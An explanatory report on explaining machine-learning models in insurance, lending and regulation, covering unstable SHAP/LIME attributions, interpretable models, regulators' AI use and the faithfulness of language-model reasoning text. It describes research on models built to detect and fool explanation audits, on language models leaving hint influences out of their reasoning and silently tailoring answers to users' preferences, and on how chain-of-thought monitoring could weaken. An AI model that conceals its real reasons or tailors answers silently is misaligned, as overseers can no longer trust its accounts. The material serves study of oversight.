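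Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods outside the worst case, on neural networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each and compared what the explanations implied with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in almost all of the tests. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but nobody could have predicted when. The tests don't show how often SHAP would mislead people about boosted trees, but the example of the three insurers shows that it can happen with only two inputs.

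Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the explanation is for and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, the model has ten inputs and its output cannot change too abruptly. An examiner wants to know whether a 5 percent change in those inputs can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 queries, which is few for a computer, would detect over 90 percent of the cases where it can, with no false alarms. The young city driver needs only two queries, one for each fact she might change.

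### Unstable and conflicting explanations

Two customers who are almost identical should presumably get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested whether they do. For each case x they searched for the similar case x′ whose explanation E differed most, relative to how far apart the two cases were:

L(x) = maximum of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

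Researchers applied LIME and SHAP to random forests, which are models made of many decision trees, on several standard datasets. In data on Boston house prices, they found pairs of nearly identical entries with considerably different explanations. In a simple two-input example, the explanations were stable for a linear model but varied much more for a neural network.

The model itself may cause some of this instability. If a boosted-tree model raises the premium sharply for drivers under 25, two drivers born a month apart, one on each side of that cutoff, should get different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that it may be unreasonable to expect stable explanations of an unstable model. It is more troubling when similar customers get different explanations for nearly the same premium.

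More recently, researchers have studied how explanations change when a firm retrains its model. Suppose an insurer's data include both a driver's age and the number of years since the driving test. The two are so closely related that the trees can use either one. The choice may depend on the random seed, the number that starts the random choices in training. The insurer could retrain the model on the same data, quote almost the same premiums, and find that the main reason given for a premium has changed from age to experience.

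In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of inputs can avoid this problem entirely, and they checked the proof by computer. If two inputs are interchangeable, some good models will rely more on the first and others on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore has to change from model to model, while one that stays the same will be wrong about some of them unless it reports a tie. This means a ranking can't be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at the same time.

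One study found unstable rankings of factors in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. In its lending example, a model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. A rejected applicant could therefore get a different main reason depending on a random number used in training.

To keep the rankings of inputs from flipping, they propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP results, and reporting a tie where the data don't separate two inputs. In their tests, this brought the rate of flips below 1 percent. But if a firm makes its decisions with only one of the 25 models, the average also describes models that had no part in the decision. An insurer could avoid this by quoting the average premium of all 25. The explanation would then match the quote, because the SHAP amounts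 for an average of models are the average of their SHAP amounts. The combined model would be even larger, but its explanations would be steadier.

Different methods can also disagree about the same output of the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often met such disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods, using measures such as

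feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists / k

The researchers also compared how the methods ranked the inputs and whether each input raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed, and they disagreed more on German Credit than on a dataset about criminal defendants, which has only seven inputs. The researchers showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, most of whom had used such methods. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

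*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these conflicts are less alarming than they look. Methods that use different references or alter the inputs differently measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. In the premium example, SHAP's 500 for youth and LIME's 600 are both correct by their own definitions. A conflict is informative only if the methods use the same reference and settings.

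Methods may also agree better about a model as a whole than about single cases. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared five methods on income and credit data by removing the inputs that each ranked highest and retraining the model. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for all five, so they had found comparably important inputs. That is reassuring for a validator who wants to know what a credit model relies on in general, but a rejected applicant still has several explanations and cannot tell which one answers her question.

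### When the explainer has something to hide

LIME and SHAP both ask the model about invented people, and a dishonest firm can exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that behave differently when they detect such a query:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real applicant, and ψ(x) otherwise

On the German Credit dataset, the hidden model f judged applicants only by gender, while the harmless model ψ used the size of the loan instalments relative to income. A random forest trained on both real and altered applicant records learned to tell them apart, which was fairly easy because altered records often combine facts in unusual ways.

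LIME then ranked the harmless input first for 91 percent of test applicants, although gender still decided all of their cases. The version built to deceive SHAP moved gender out of first place for 85 percent. It was less practical for the imaginary lender because it matched the openly biased model's decisions for only 80 percent of applicants.

Researchers have since proposed defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025), but a supervisor could more simply compare the model's decisions on real applications from men and women. This would expose the discrimination, because the model has to treat them differently to be of any use to the lender. A supervisor with access to the code could also look for the part that detects invented applicants.

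A firm may be able to influence an explanation in its favor without cheating. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations, such as a developer looking for faults in her own model, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't challenge. The bank can choose the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and, to some extent, the model itself. Each choice may be defensible, but together they give the bank a great deal of control over the explanation.

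In their experiments, four methods gave four different explanations of one model's prediction about the same person. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference set from everyone to the person's own group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other. The choice of reference also matters in the premium example. Suppose the insurer has weak evidence for its city surcharge and wants to avoid discussing it. It can compare the young driver with an older driver in the city, and SHAP will attribute nothing to her address. The calculation is correct, and comparing her with her neighbours sounds fair.

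Supervisors could reduce this freedom by prescribing a method, its settings and a reference for each type of decision. Such a standard can be useful even if no explanation is objectively the right one, which is the objection Bordt and colleagues would raise. Accounting rules also prescribe one of several defensible conventions, which makes companies easier to compare and makes it harder for them to present their results too favourably.

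Such a rule would still leave the firm free to choose its model. Bordt and colleagues found that a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of their predictions on a diabetes dataset, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise studies accurate models of different types that differ in which inputs matter. Its datasets include two on credit.

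Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner to ignore the firm's explanations and test the model herself. Checking an explanation already requires the right to query the model, and with that right she can look for discrimination or other faults directly. This seems right for a supervisor with the necessary staff and legal powers. Customers' ability to test a model varies more. The young driver may be able to type a different address into the insurer's website and see the new price, but a company that a tax authority has selected for audit can't submit an altered return to see whether the model would still have selected it.

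### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such explanations can't be completely faithful, she reasoned, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original. Because an explanation will sometimes differ from the model, the reader can't know when to believe it.

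Her argument is strongest against methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which are incomplete but exactly right about the cases they describe. "You would pay 800 outside the city" is true however complicated the model is. But counterfactuals don't help a validator much, because the faults may be in cases that nobody thought to query.

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) apply the same idea to government policy in *Explainable AI Policy*. They want policy to distinguish explanations built into a model from those added afterwards, especially where the risks are high. All three work for a company with its own technique for building explainable models, so they would probably benefit from such a rule.

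The usual objection to Rudin is that readable models predict less well. She called it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off, and much of the evidence since then comes from generalised additive models. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review by Rudin and co-authors, explains, these add up a separate curve for each input. A motor insurer could use

log(premium) = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(address) + f₃(car) + …

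Anyone can read the effect of age from a single chart. An explainable boosting machine is a modern version that learns the curves by boosting, one input at a time in rotation. It can also include terms for selected pairs of inputs, shown as heat maps. A pair term for age and address would reproduce the premium of 1,300 exactly, and the map would show the surcharge for young city drivers in one corner. The model could not represent effects that depend on a combination of three or more inputs, such as an extra surcharge for young city drivers with powerful cars.

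Studies differ on how much accuracy is lost by using a simple, readable model instead of a complex one. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieve over 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises an older comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, which found an average accuracy gap of less than 5 percent between the best opaque model and the main readable one. The review calls this gap modest, but it might matter to a lender with thin profit margins.

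Additive models have done better. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared the new generation with opaque models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. A September 2026 study, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, found practically no difference between an explainable boosting machine, which scored 0.8430, and two boosted-tree programs, which scored 0.8430 and 0.8439.

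The opaque models have improved too. When Rudin wrote, the main rivals on tabular data were boosted trees. Since then, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on many tables in advance so that they can make predictions from a new table without further training. In 2025, *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, found that these and other neural networks matched or beat boosted trees. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the leading foundation model had a rating of 1,883 on the benchmark. LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree program, had 1,483 even when several tuned models were combined. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so a 400-point gap means that the stronger model should win about ten of eleven comparisons.

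A readable model that only matches boosted trees may therefore no longer match the best opaque model. But the rating measures how often a method wins, so a method could rate highly even if it won only by tiny margins. In the health study, the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440, only 0.001 more than the explainable boosting machine. It also took about 19 minutes to make predictions for 88,413 people, compared with a tenth of a second for the readable model. Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. For example, *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single step.

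Insurers and lenders can't assume that a figure from health data applies to them. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes that, in earlier research, boosted trees and neural networks predicted motor insurance claims better than the traditional generalized linear model (GLM). An insurer would need to know how much of that gain an additive model keeps. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the best choice depends on the task. For predicting amounts, such as the cost of a claim, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas were usually the most accurate. For predicting one of two outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best. They compared the readable methods only with each other, so their results can help a lender choose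 among them but don't show how much accuracy it would lose by using one instead of a less readable model.

Readable models don't remove every problem either. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that additive models can be equally accurate and still show different or even contradictory patterns. One model might attribute risk to age and another to years of experience, just as SHAP's attributions can change when a model is retrained. But everyone can see which pattern the insurer has chosen and ask for evidence. Chang and colleagues also warn that models restricted to a few inputs can miss patterns and be unfair to small groups. Young city drivers could be such a group. If the insurer leaves out the term for age and address to keep the model short, the other drivers pay more as a result.

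*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what each increase in complexity adds. A supervisor could ask an insurer for that comparison, on the insurer's own data, before looking at any post hoc explanation. The insurer will find it hard to justify using boosted trees if an additive model predicts claims almost as well, but it has a real argument for keeping them if the additive model does much worse.

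## Which models do regulators use, and are they in the underwriter's position?

A supervisor that asks an insurer to justify a complex model may be using one itself. In October 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it planned to become an "agentic regulator". It wants to use AI to automate more of its supervision, analyse what firms are doing and intervene sooner (Law360, *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*). The same month Michael Selig, chair of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said his agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

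In November the heads of ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, and AMLA, its anti-money-laundering authority, discussed how they want to change their own working methods and what stands in the way (Paperjam, *L'IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*). Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported on 4 December that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communication. The article covers ESMA and the National Futures Association, the self-regulatory body of the American derivatives industry.

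Some of these uses are still only planned. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a June 2026 speech, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said the authority was "exploring" AI agents as a "first responder" in its monitoring of wholesale markets. In a draft October speech, he described agents that would review cases, combine firms' returns and intelligence, and point out gaps to staff. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that the draft gives no timetable and leaves judgments about market manipulation to specialists.

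Unlike language-model tools such as the US Food and Drug Administration's Elsa, which work mainly with text, predictive models produce a ranking, a flag or a score. Regulators have used them for years.

### What the inventories count

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures, commissioned the 2020 study *Government by Algorithm*. The study found 157 uses of AI at 64 federal agencies. Two years later, a GAO survey counted more than 1,200 uses, including planned ones. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for the Conference, cites both figures and suspects that both are incomplete.

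The government's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. A growth rate calculated from these three numbers would be misleading, because the people who compiled them counted different things. Many of the systems in the latest inventory are not in operation. According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the list from the official file, agencies had deployed 1,040 of them, were piloting 440, had 1,479 at an earlier stage, and had retired 314.

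It is harder to say how many of these belong to regulators. The inventory lists 285 systems under law enforcement and 56 under benefits processing. But "law enforcement" seems to mean mostly policing and border control. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 170 such uses at the Department of Justice and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security, which together would make up about nine in ten of the 285. FedScoop also reports that agencies left the category blank for a significant portion of their entries.

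Agencies also have to mark "high-impact" uses, a label that replaced the Biden administration's "rights- and safety-impacting". Government Executive (2026) counts 445 such uses, nearly half at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

The IRS entries in Treasury's AI inventory show how little an outsider can learn from it. The inventory lists 61 uses at the IRS and 26 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. FedScoop searched the IRS entries for "enforcement" and "collections" and found nothing, according to its article *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. Yet the IRS has used a model to select corporate returns for examination since 2021. The inventory may describe that model in other words, but a company that searched for those two terms would not find it. In December 2023, GAO had already recommended that 15 agencies update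 their inventories to include required information.

### From a ranking to a decision

How an official uses a model's output matters more here than the type of model. At one end, the official uses a ranking to decide where to look. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the University of Chicago built a trial model to choose which facilities to inspect under a federal hazardous waste law. Karanicolas reports that it improved the detection of violations by 47 percent. This is a relative increase, so if inspectors had been finding violations at 20 of every 100 sites they visited, they would now find them at about 29 and find none at the other 71. Whatever a site's ranking, an inspector still has to go there to check for violations such as leaking drums.

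The IRS's model for large partnerships is also a ranking tool, but nearly all of its first audits to close changed nothing.

Other tools flag trades or filings for an investigator. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses the Abnormal Trading and Link Analysis System (ATLAS) to look for insider trading. ATLAS uses trading records to compare the behaviour of traders who made money with that of traders who lost it. To take an invented case, it might flag someone who usually buys a few hundred dollars' worth of shares at a time but puts $80,000 into one company two days before a takeover bid. A related SEC tool looks for unusual patterns and relationships among traders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight*. It might flag five people who had never traded the same share before but all bought into one company on the same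 afternoon.

The IRS has a tool that flags possible fraud when the outputs of several machine-learning models pass a confidence threshold. A staff member then reviews the flag. Such a flag is harder to explain than a single model's score, because the models' outputs may depend on different parts of the return. One might reflect an unusually large refund and another a suspicious employer, and the reviewer needs to know which to check.

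A third group of models estimates how risky a firm is. The SEC's Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment tool, CIRA, takes in companies' filings and uses historical data to predict misconduct. SEC staff can then look into the companies whose filings seem suspicious. An estimate like this can stay useful for longer than a flag on one trade, because a supervisor can use it again when deciding how often to visit a firm or how closely to read its next report.

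Little is public about how accurate the SEC's tools are. Karanicolas gives four examples of enforcement tools: ATLAS, CIRA, the EPA's model and a program for finding invasive pests at ports. Only the EPA's model comes with an accuracy figure.

In other systems, the output is the decision or very close to it. Several American states automated the allocation of care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In Arkansas, Idaho and elsewhere, this led to drastic cuts in services for housebound patients. Karanicolas writes that the patients' complaints went unheeded until the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho and Legal Aid of Arkansas sued.

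Courts use a similar tool, COMPAS, which a private contractor built to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It turns answers to a questionnaire into a risk score, which judges have used in bail hearings and sentencing. In 2016 an investigation found that the tool tended to put Black defendants in a higher risk category and white defendants in a lower one. The contractor had missed this because it checked the scores for accuracy without comparing how errors affected people of different races.

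The FCA may be moving slightly towards this end of the range. Its programme for 2026/27 includes an internal tool to speed up authorisations, the decisions on whether a firm may do business. Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* adds that people will still make the decisions.

### When an official only passes on a number

An underwriter who quotes a premium of 1,300 and cannot explain it is in an awkward position because the number alone determines what the customer is offered. She can pay 1,300 or go without the policy. Nobody visits her, watches her drive or asks for her side of the story first.

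Among the public examples, officials who use the Medicaid programs come closest to the underwriter's position. Suppose an official has to tell a disabled man that his home care will fall from 50 hours a week to 30 because the program gave that number. She doesn't know which of his answers made the difference. If the company that sold the program doesn't know either, nobody can tell him whether the cut reflects his condition, a mistyped answer or a fault in the formula. The comparison with the underwriter is then fair, and if anything the official's position is worse, since home care matters more than a car.

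Vendors often claim that the details of their models are trade secrets. Karanicolas points out that governments can require openness when they buy a system, though they don't always do so. Such a requirement would be enough if the vendor is withholding a simple formula, but if the model is a large neural network that the vendor can't explain either, the agency's staff would get a file they still couldn't interpret.

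The Cambridge SupTech Lab, a university group that works with financial authorities on their own technology, argues that a model built in-house gives an authority more control but can be just as opaque as one built elsewhere. It also found that 55 percent of financial authorities had too few staff with data-analytics skills. A regulator may be worse off than an insurer in this respect, because a small authority may have nobody to ask about the model, while an underwriter can ask an actuary and a data scientist who each know part of the answer.

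Regulators also have a reason to make their models harder to understand. A firm that knew what triggers an inspection could change its behavior to avoid one. An agency can guard against this by making the model more complex, changing it periodically or adding some randomness. But *Government by Algorithm* warned, as Karanicolas recounts, that these measures make the model less interpretable. The agency's own staff then understand less of it, as do the firms.

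In 2021, the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron questioned why agencies are needed if their officials only pass on numbers. Legislatures give agencies power largely because agencies have expertise, so if a contractor's tool does the work, Congress could hire the contractor directly. The argument goes too far where officials still investigate and decide, but it is hard to answer where they don't. Many motor insurers have already decided that they don't need underwriters to pass on prices, and quote them on a website instead.

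### When a score only starts an inquiry

The comparison is much weaker for a tool like ATLAS. A flag from ATLAS is not enough to fine anyone. Investigators still have to find out who the trader knows, when they spoke and what was said, and persuade a court with that evidence. The trader can answer the whole case without hearing about the score, much as a defendant can answer a case that began with an anonymous tip. The reasons for the penalty are in the evidence, so an official can state them in full even if the model is opaque.

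A recent German proposal relies on the same separation. Björn Fastabend, who heads a data unit at BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, suggests running AI automatically on every report that banks file. According to XBRL's *AI on autopilot?*, machine learning would find statistical anomalies, and a language model would then explain why they might matter. Staff would check the findings with conventional analysis tools. Any finding that led to regulatory action would need a complete audit trail.

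Checking a model's output against a bank's filings should work well for findings about the past. If the model flags a bank because its liquid assets fell by a third in one quarter, a supervisor can confirm the fall from the filing without knowing how the model found it. But the supervisor can't check a prediction this way. If the model gives a bank a 30 percent chance of serious trouble within two years, the filing contains no figure that would confirm it, and an official who acts on that estimate is again in the underwriter's position.

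The separation also requires somebody to do the checking. Karanicolas warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful, and the volume of data alone can make it difficult. The FCA has a billion rows of data a day to work with, so a tool that flagged only one row in a million would give staff 1,000 flags a day. An AI agent that works as a "first responder" would presumably dismiss most of them. No person investigates the flags it dismisses, so the output is final in those cases.

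The same goes for rankings. For firms near the top of the list, a ranking only starts an inquiry, but it also rules out an inquiry this year for firms further down. The lower-ranked firms are unlikely to object, but their workers, customers and neighbours might have a reason to.

### What the underwriter's customer can do

A driver who gets a quote of 1,300 from one insurer doesn't need to understand its model if a rival offers her 960. A company that the tax authority selects for audit can't go to another one, and a claimant can't take his case to a rival welfare office.

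Competition also protects customers by exposing bad models. An insurer with a bad model loses the drivers it overcharges and attracts the ones it undercharges, which is a sign that its model is wrong. A regulator gets no such sign, because it keeps all of its firms even if its model is bad.

Even partial competition gives drivers a choice that a regulated firm doesn't have, but this advantage is limited. Most countries require drivers to buy motor insurance, and switching insurers won't help much if they all use the same vendor's score for an address.

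A public authority also owes people fuller reasons than an insurer does. A customer can refuse an insurer's quote, but an audit or a cut in benefits is an exercise of state power. In the United States, for example, a court can set aside an agency's decision that it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious". Karanicolas sees this as a problem for agencies whose staff cannot explain what their tools produce. Insurers have legal duties too, such as justifying their rates to state regulators. But they can usually defend a price by showing that similar customers cost more on average, while it is much less acceptable for an authority to tell a person that people like him tend to break the law.

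Tax collection depends on most people filing honest returns without being forced to. Karanicolas argues that people are more willing to comply with an authority they consider legitimate. Audits that seem arbitrary may therefore lead people who would have paid their taxes to look for ways not to, whereas an insurer may lose some customers if its prices seem arbitrary.

### The firms nobody inspects

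Underwriters and regulators differ most in what they find out afterwards. An insurer learns what nearly all of its customers cost, because customers file claims without being asked. A regulator usually learns whether a firm broke the rules only if it inspects that firm. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the regulator has "labels", the true answers a model needs for training, only for the cases it selected.

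Suppose a labour inspectorate oversees 500 building firms and 500 cleaning firms and can make 120 visits a year. Unknown to the inspectorate, 10 percent of the building firms and 20 percent of the cleaning firms underpay their staff. Last year inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen building firms and 20 cleaning firms. Cleaners often work at night in other companies' buildings, so the inspectors chose cleaning firms that were easy to find, with a proper office and tidy records. Such firms seldom underpay.

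| | Building firms | Cleaning firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 500 | 500 |
| Firms that really underpay | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
| Firms inspected | 100 | 20 |
| Violations found | 10 | 1 |
| Rate in the training data | 10% | 5% |

A model trained on these results will rate builders as twice as risky as cleaning firms, when they are half as risky. If the inspectorate follows the model and makes all 120 of its visits to builders, it will find about 12 violations, up from 11 the year before. Its hit rate, the share of visits that turn up a violation, will have risen from 9.2 to 10 percent, so it can truthfully report that the model is an improvement. But 120 visits to randomly chosen cleaning firms would have found about 24 violations.

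Retraining the model won't help, because the new data contain no cleaning firms. Counting every uninspected firm as law-abiding would make things worse, because builders would then appear ten times as risky as cleaning firms, with 10 violations in 500 against 1 in 500.

An insurer that made the same mistake would soon notice. Suppose it covered all 1,000 firms against claims for unpaid wages and charged the cleaning firms half as much as the builders. If the workers at every firm that underpaid made a claim, the insurer would receive claims from 100 cleaning firms and 50 builders, and it would change its prices. Insurers never learn what the people they turned away would have cost, and lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse. But an insurer does learn what each of its customers costs, including the ones it thought were safe.

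No explanation method would reveal the inspectorate's mistake. SHAP, for example, would correctly show that the model gives a firm a low score mainly because it is a cleaning firm. An official would probably find this reasonable, since inspectors have hardly ever caught a cleaning firm. An inherently interpretable model would be no better. A two-line table with "builders: 10%" and "cleaning firms: 5%" is as readable as a model can be, but it is still wrong about cleaning firms.

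The real examples raise the same doubt. If the EPA's partners tested their model on past inspections, the 47 percent improvement applies only to the kinds of site that inspectors used to visit. CIRA learns from historical data, and if only the misconduct that the SEC uncovered is labeled as misconduct in those data, a type of fraud that the SEC has always missed is recorded as honest accounting. The IRS's tests of its partnership models have the same gap, because they covered only returns that the models had marked as risky.

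Firms that break the rules also have a reason to move their violations to areas where the model is less likely to detect them. Karanicolas compares enforcement tools trained on old cases to a general who prepares for the last war. Motor insurers have some of the same trouble with fraudulent claims, but a 19-year-old driver can't change her age to get a lower risk rating.

The most direct remedy is to inspect some firms at random. If the inspectorate had spent 20 of its 120 visits on randomly chosen cleaning firms, it would have expected to find four violations, compared with two if it had spent those visits on builders. One year might not be enough, because 20 random visits would have about a 7 percent chance of again finding no more than one violation. After three years and 60 visits, the chance of finding violations in 5 percent or less of the visits would be about one in a thousand.

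When the model is right, random visits find fewer violations than the visits it recommends. If only 5 percent of cleaning firms really underpaid, those 20 visits would have found one violation instead of two. Random visits also burden firms that nobody has reason to suspect. However, an inspector can explain a random visit completely, which isn't possible for most of the visits a model recommends.

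A regulator needs such visits most when the harm would not come to light without them. A banking supervisor will learn of a bank failure whatever its model predicted, and a labour inspectorate will usually learn of a death on a building site. Both can compare those events with the scores they gave beforehand. But underpaid wages, hidden income and insider trading may never come to light, so a regulator that inspects only the cases its model flags has very little chance of discovering that the model is wrong.

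## Are the reasons a language model gives the real reasons for its output?

A boosted-tree model that prices motor insurance gives an underwriter only a number, so someone has to work out the reasons with a separate method. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will write out reasons when asked. It produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one, usually with some randomness.

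Suppose a food-safety authority gives a language model an inspector's report on a factory and asks whether the factory needs a second visit. If the model recommends a visit in 70 percent of runs, two officials who submit the same report will get opposite answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The boosted trees, by contrast, quoted the young city driver 1,300 every time. Both officials will get a sensible justification. One might mention the broken refrigerator, and the other the manager's promise to replace it. Reducing the model's randomness would make its answers more consistent but wouldn't make the justifications more accurate.

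The authority probably also rents the model. The vendor runs it on its own computers, seldom discloses what it used to train the model, and can replace it with a new version. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that models from outside suppliers make it even harder for banks to comply with rules on model risk. SHAP and LIME don't help much, because the input is a report of several thousand words instead of 20 facts about a driver.

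### What an official might see

If an official asks the model why it recommended a visit, the model writes a justification by continuing the conversation, which already includes its recommendation. Nothing in this process guarantees that the justification matches the computation that led to the recommendation.

She might instead see the reasoning text, also called the chain of thought, which many recent models write before they answer. This text is more likely to reflect the real reasons, because the model uses it to produce the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a September 2026 paper, cites research showing that the text tends to reflect the real reasons when the model needs it to do the task. But it also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

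Researchers can trace the model's internal computation by recording which parts of the network were active and how they affected one another. The model doesn't write this record, so it can't be the model's rationalisation, but people have to interpret it.

An authority that rents a model may not get the full reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed vendors' documentation, reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of this text. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning text by default. An official who reads a summary has to trust both the reasoning text and the way it was summarized.

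### Testing reasoning text with hints

Researchers usually don't know a model's real reasons, so they can't compare them with its reasoning text. But they can supply a reason themselves and see whether the text mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Each model first answered a question without a hint. It then got the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model had chosen B before and now chose C, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint:

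faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer. The rate was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's tests, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 influenced answers, or 69.7 percent, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent.

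Much of that difference may come from the tests. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39 to 74.8 percent. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime. Another way of judging the same answers raised Young's own average from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. An authority therefore shouldn't treat any of these figures as the probability that a given explanation is true. Comparisons within one study are more informative, such as how the rate varied with the type of hint:

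| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

A regulator's files contain a lot of information like the two hints that models acknowledged least often. A file may show that the authority found against the same firm last year, or that a senior colleague considers the firm dishonest. Either could influence a model's recommendation without appearing in the reasons the model gives.

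Officials who see only the final answer are less likely to see the hint mentioned. A keyword search, which is cruder than the main test, found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it found the hint in 93 percent of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested a situation closer to office work. They asked 15 open-weight models for opinions on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied information about the user's views. Sometimes this was in the user's message, and sometimes a software tool returned the same text, as it would when a model searches someone's emails. The researchers counted how often the answer followed the user's preference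 while the reasoning text recorded no decision to do so:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60 percent of those record the decision, the other 40 percent are silently tailored, which is 20 percent of all answers. For all 15 models, silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with retrieved text. This matters for a regulator because its models may get most of their information from retrieved files.

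Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two kinds of delivery for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often tailored their answers to the user's own message without saying so.

### Is reasoning text still worth reading?

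Reasoning text can help overseers detect misbehaviour even when it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that overseers who read it detect more misbehaviour than those who see only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning is usually more informative. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering mention influences on their answers significantly more often than other models do.

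However, how much the reasoning text adds depends on the case. Gema and colleagues had another language model look for answers tailored to a preference. Given a random pair of one tailored and one untailored answer, it would have picked the tailored one 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Reading the reasoning text improved its score by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it was in retrieved text. A weaker model doing the same task gained slightly more from the reasoning text in both cases.

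The text may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined two abilities that could cause this. One is solving problems without writing out any reasoning. A model that can do this has less need to write down its real reasons. The researchers found that this ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture.

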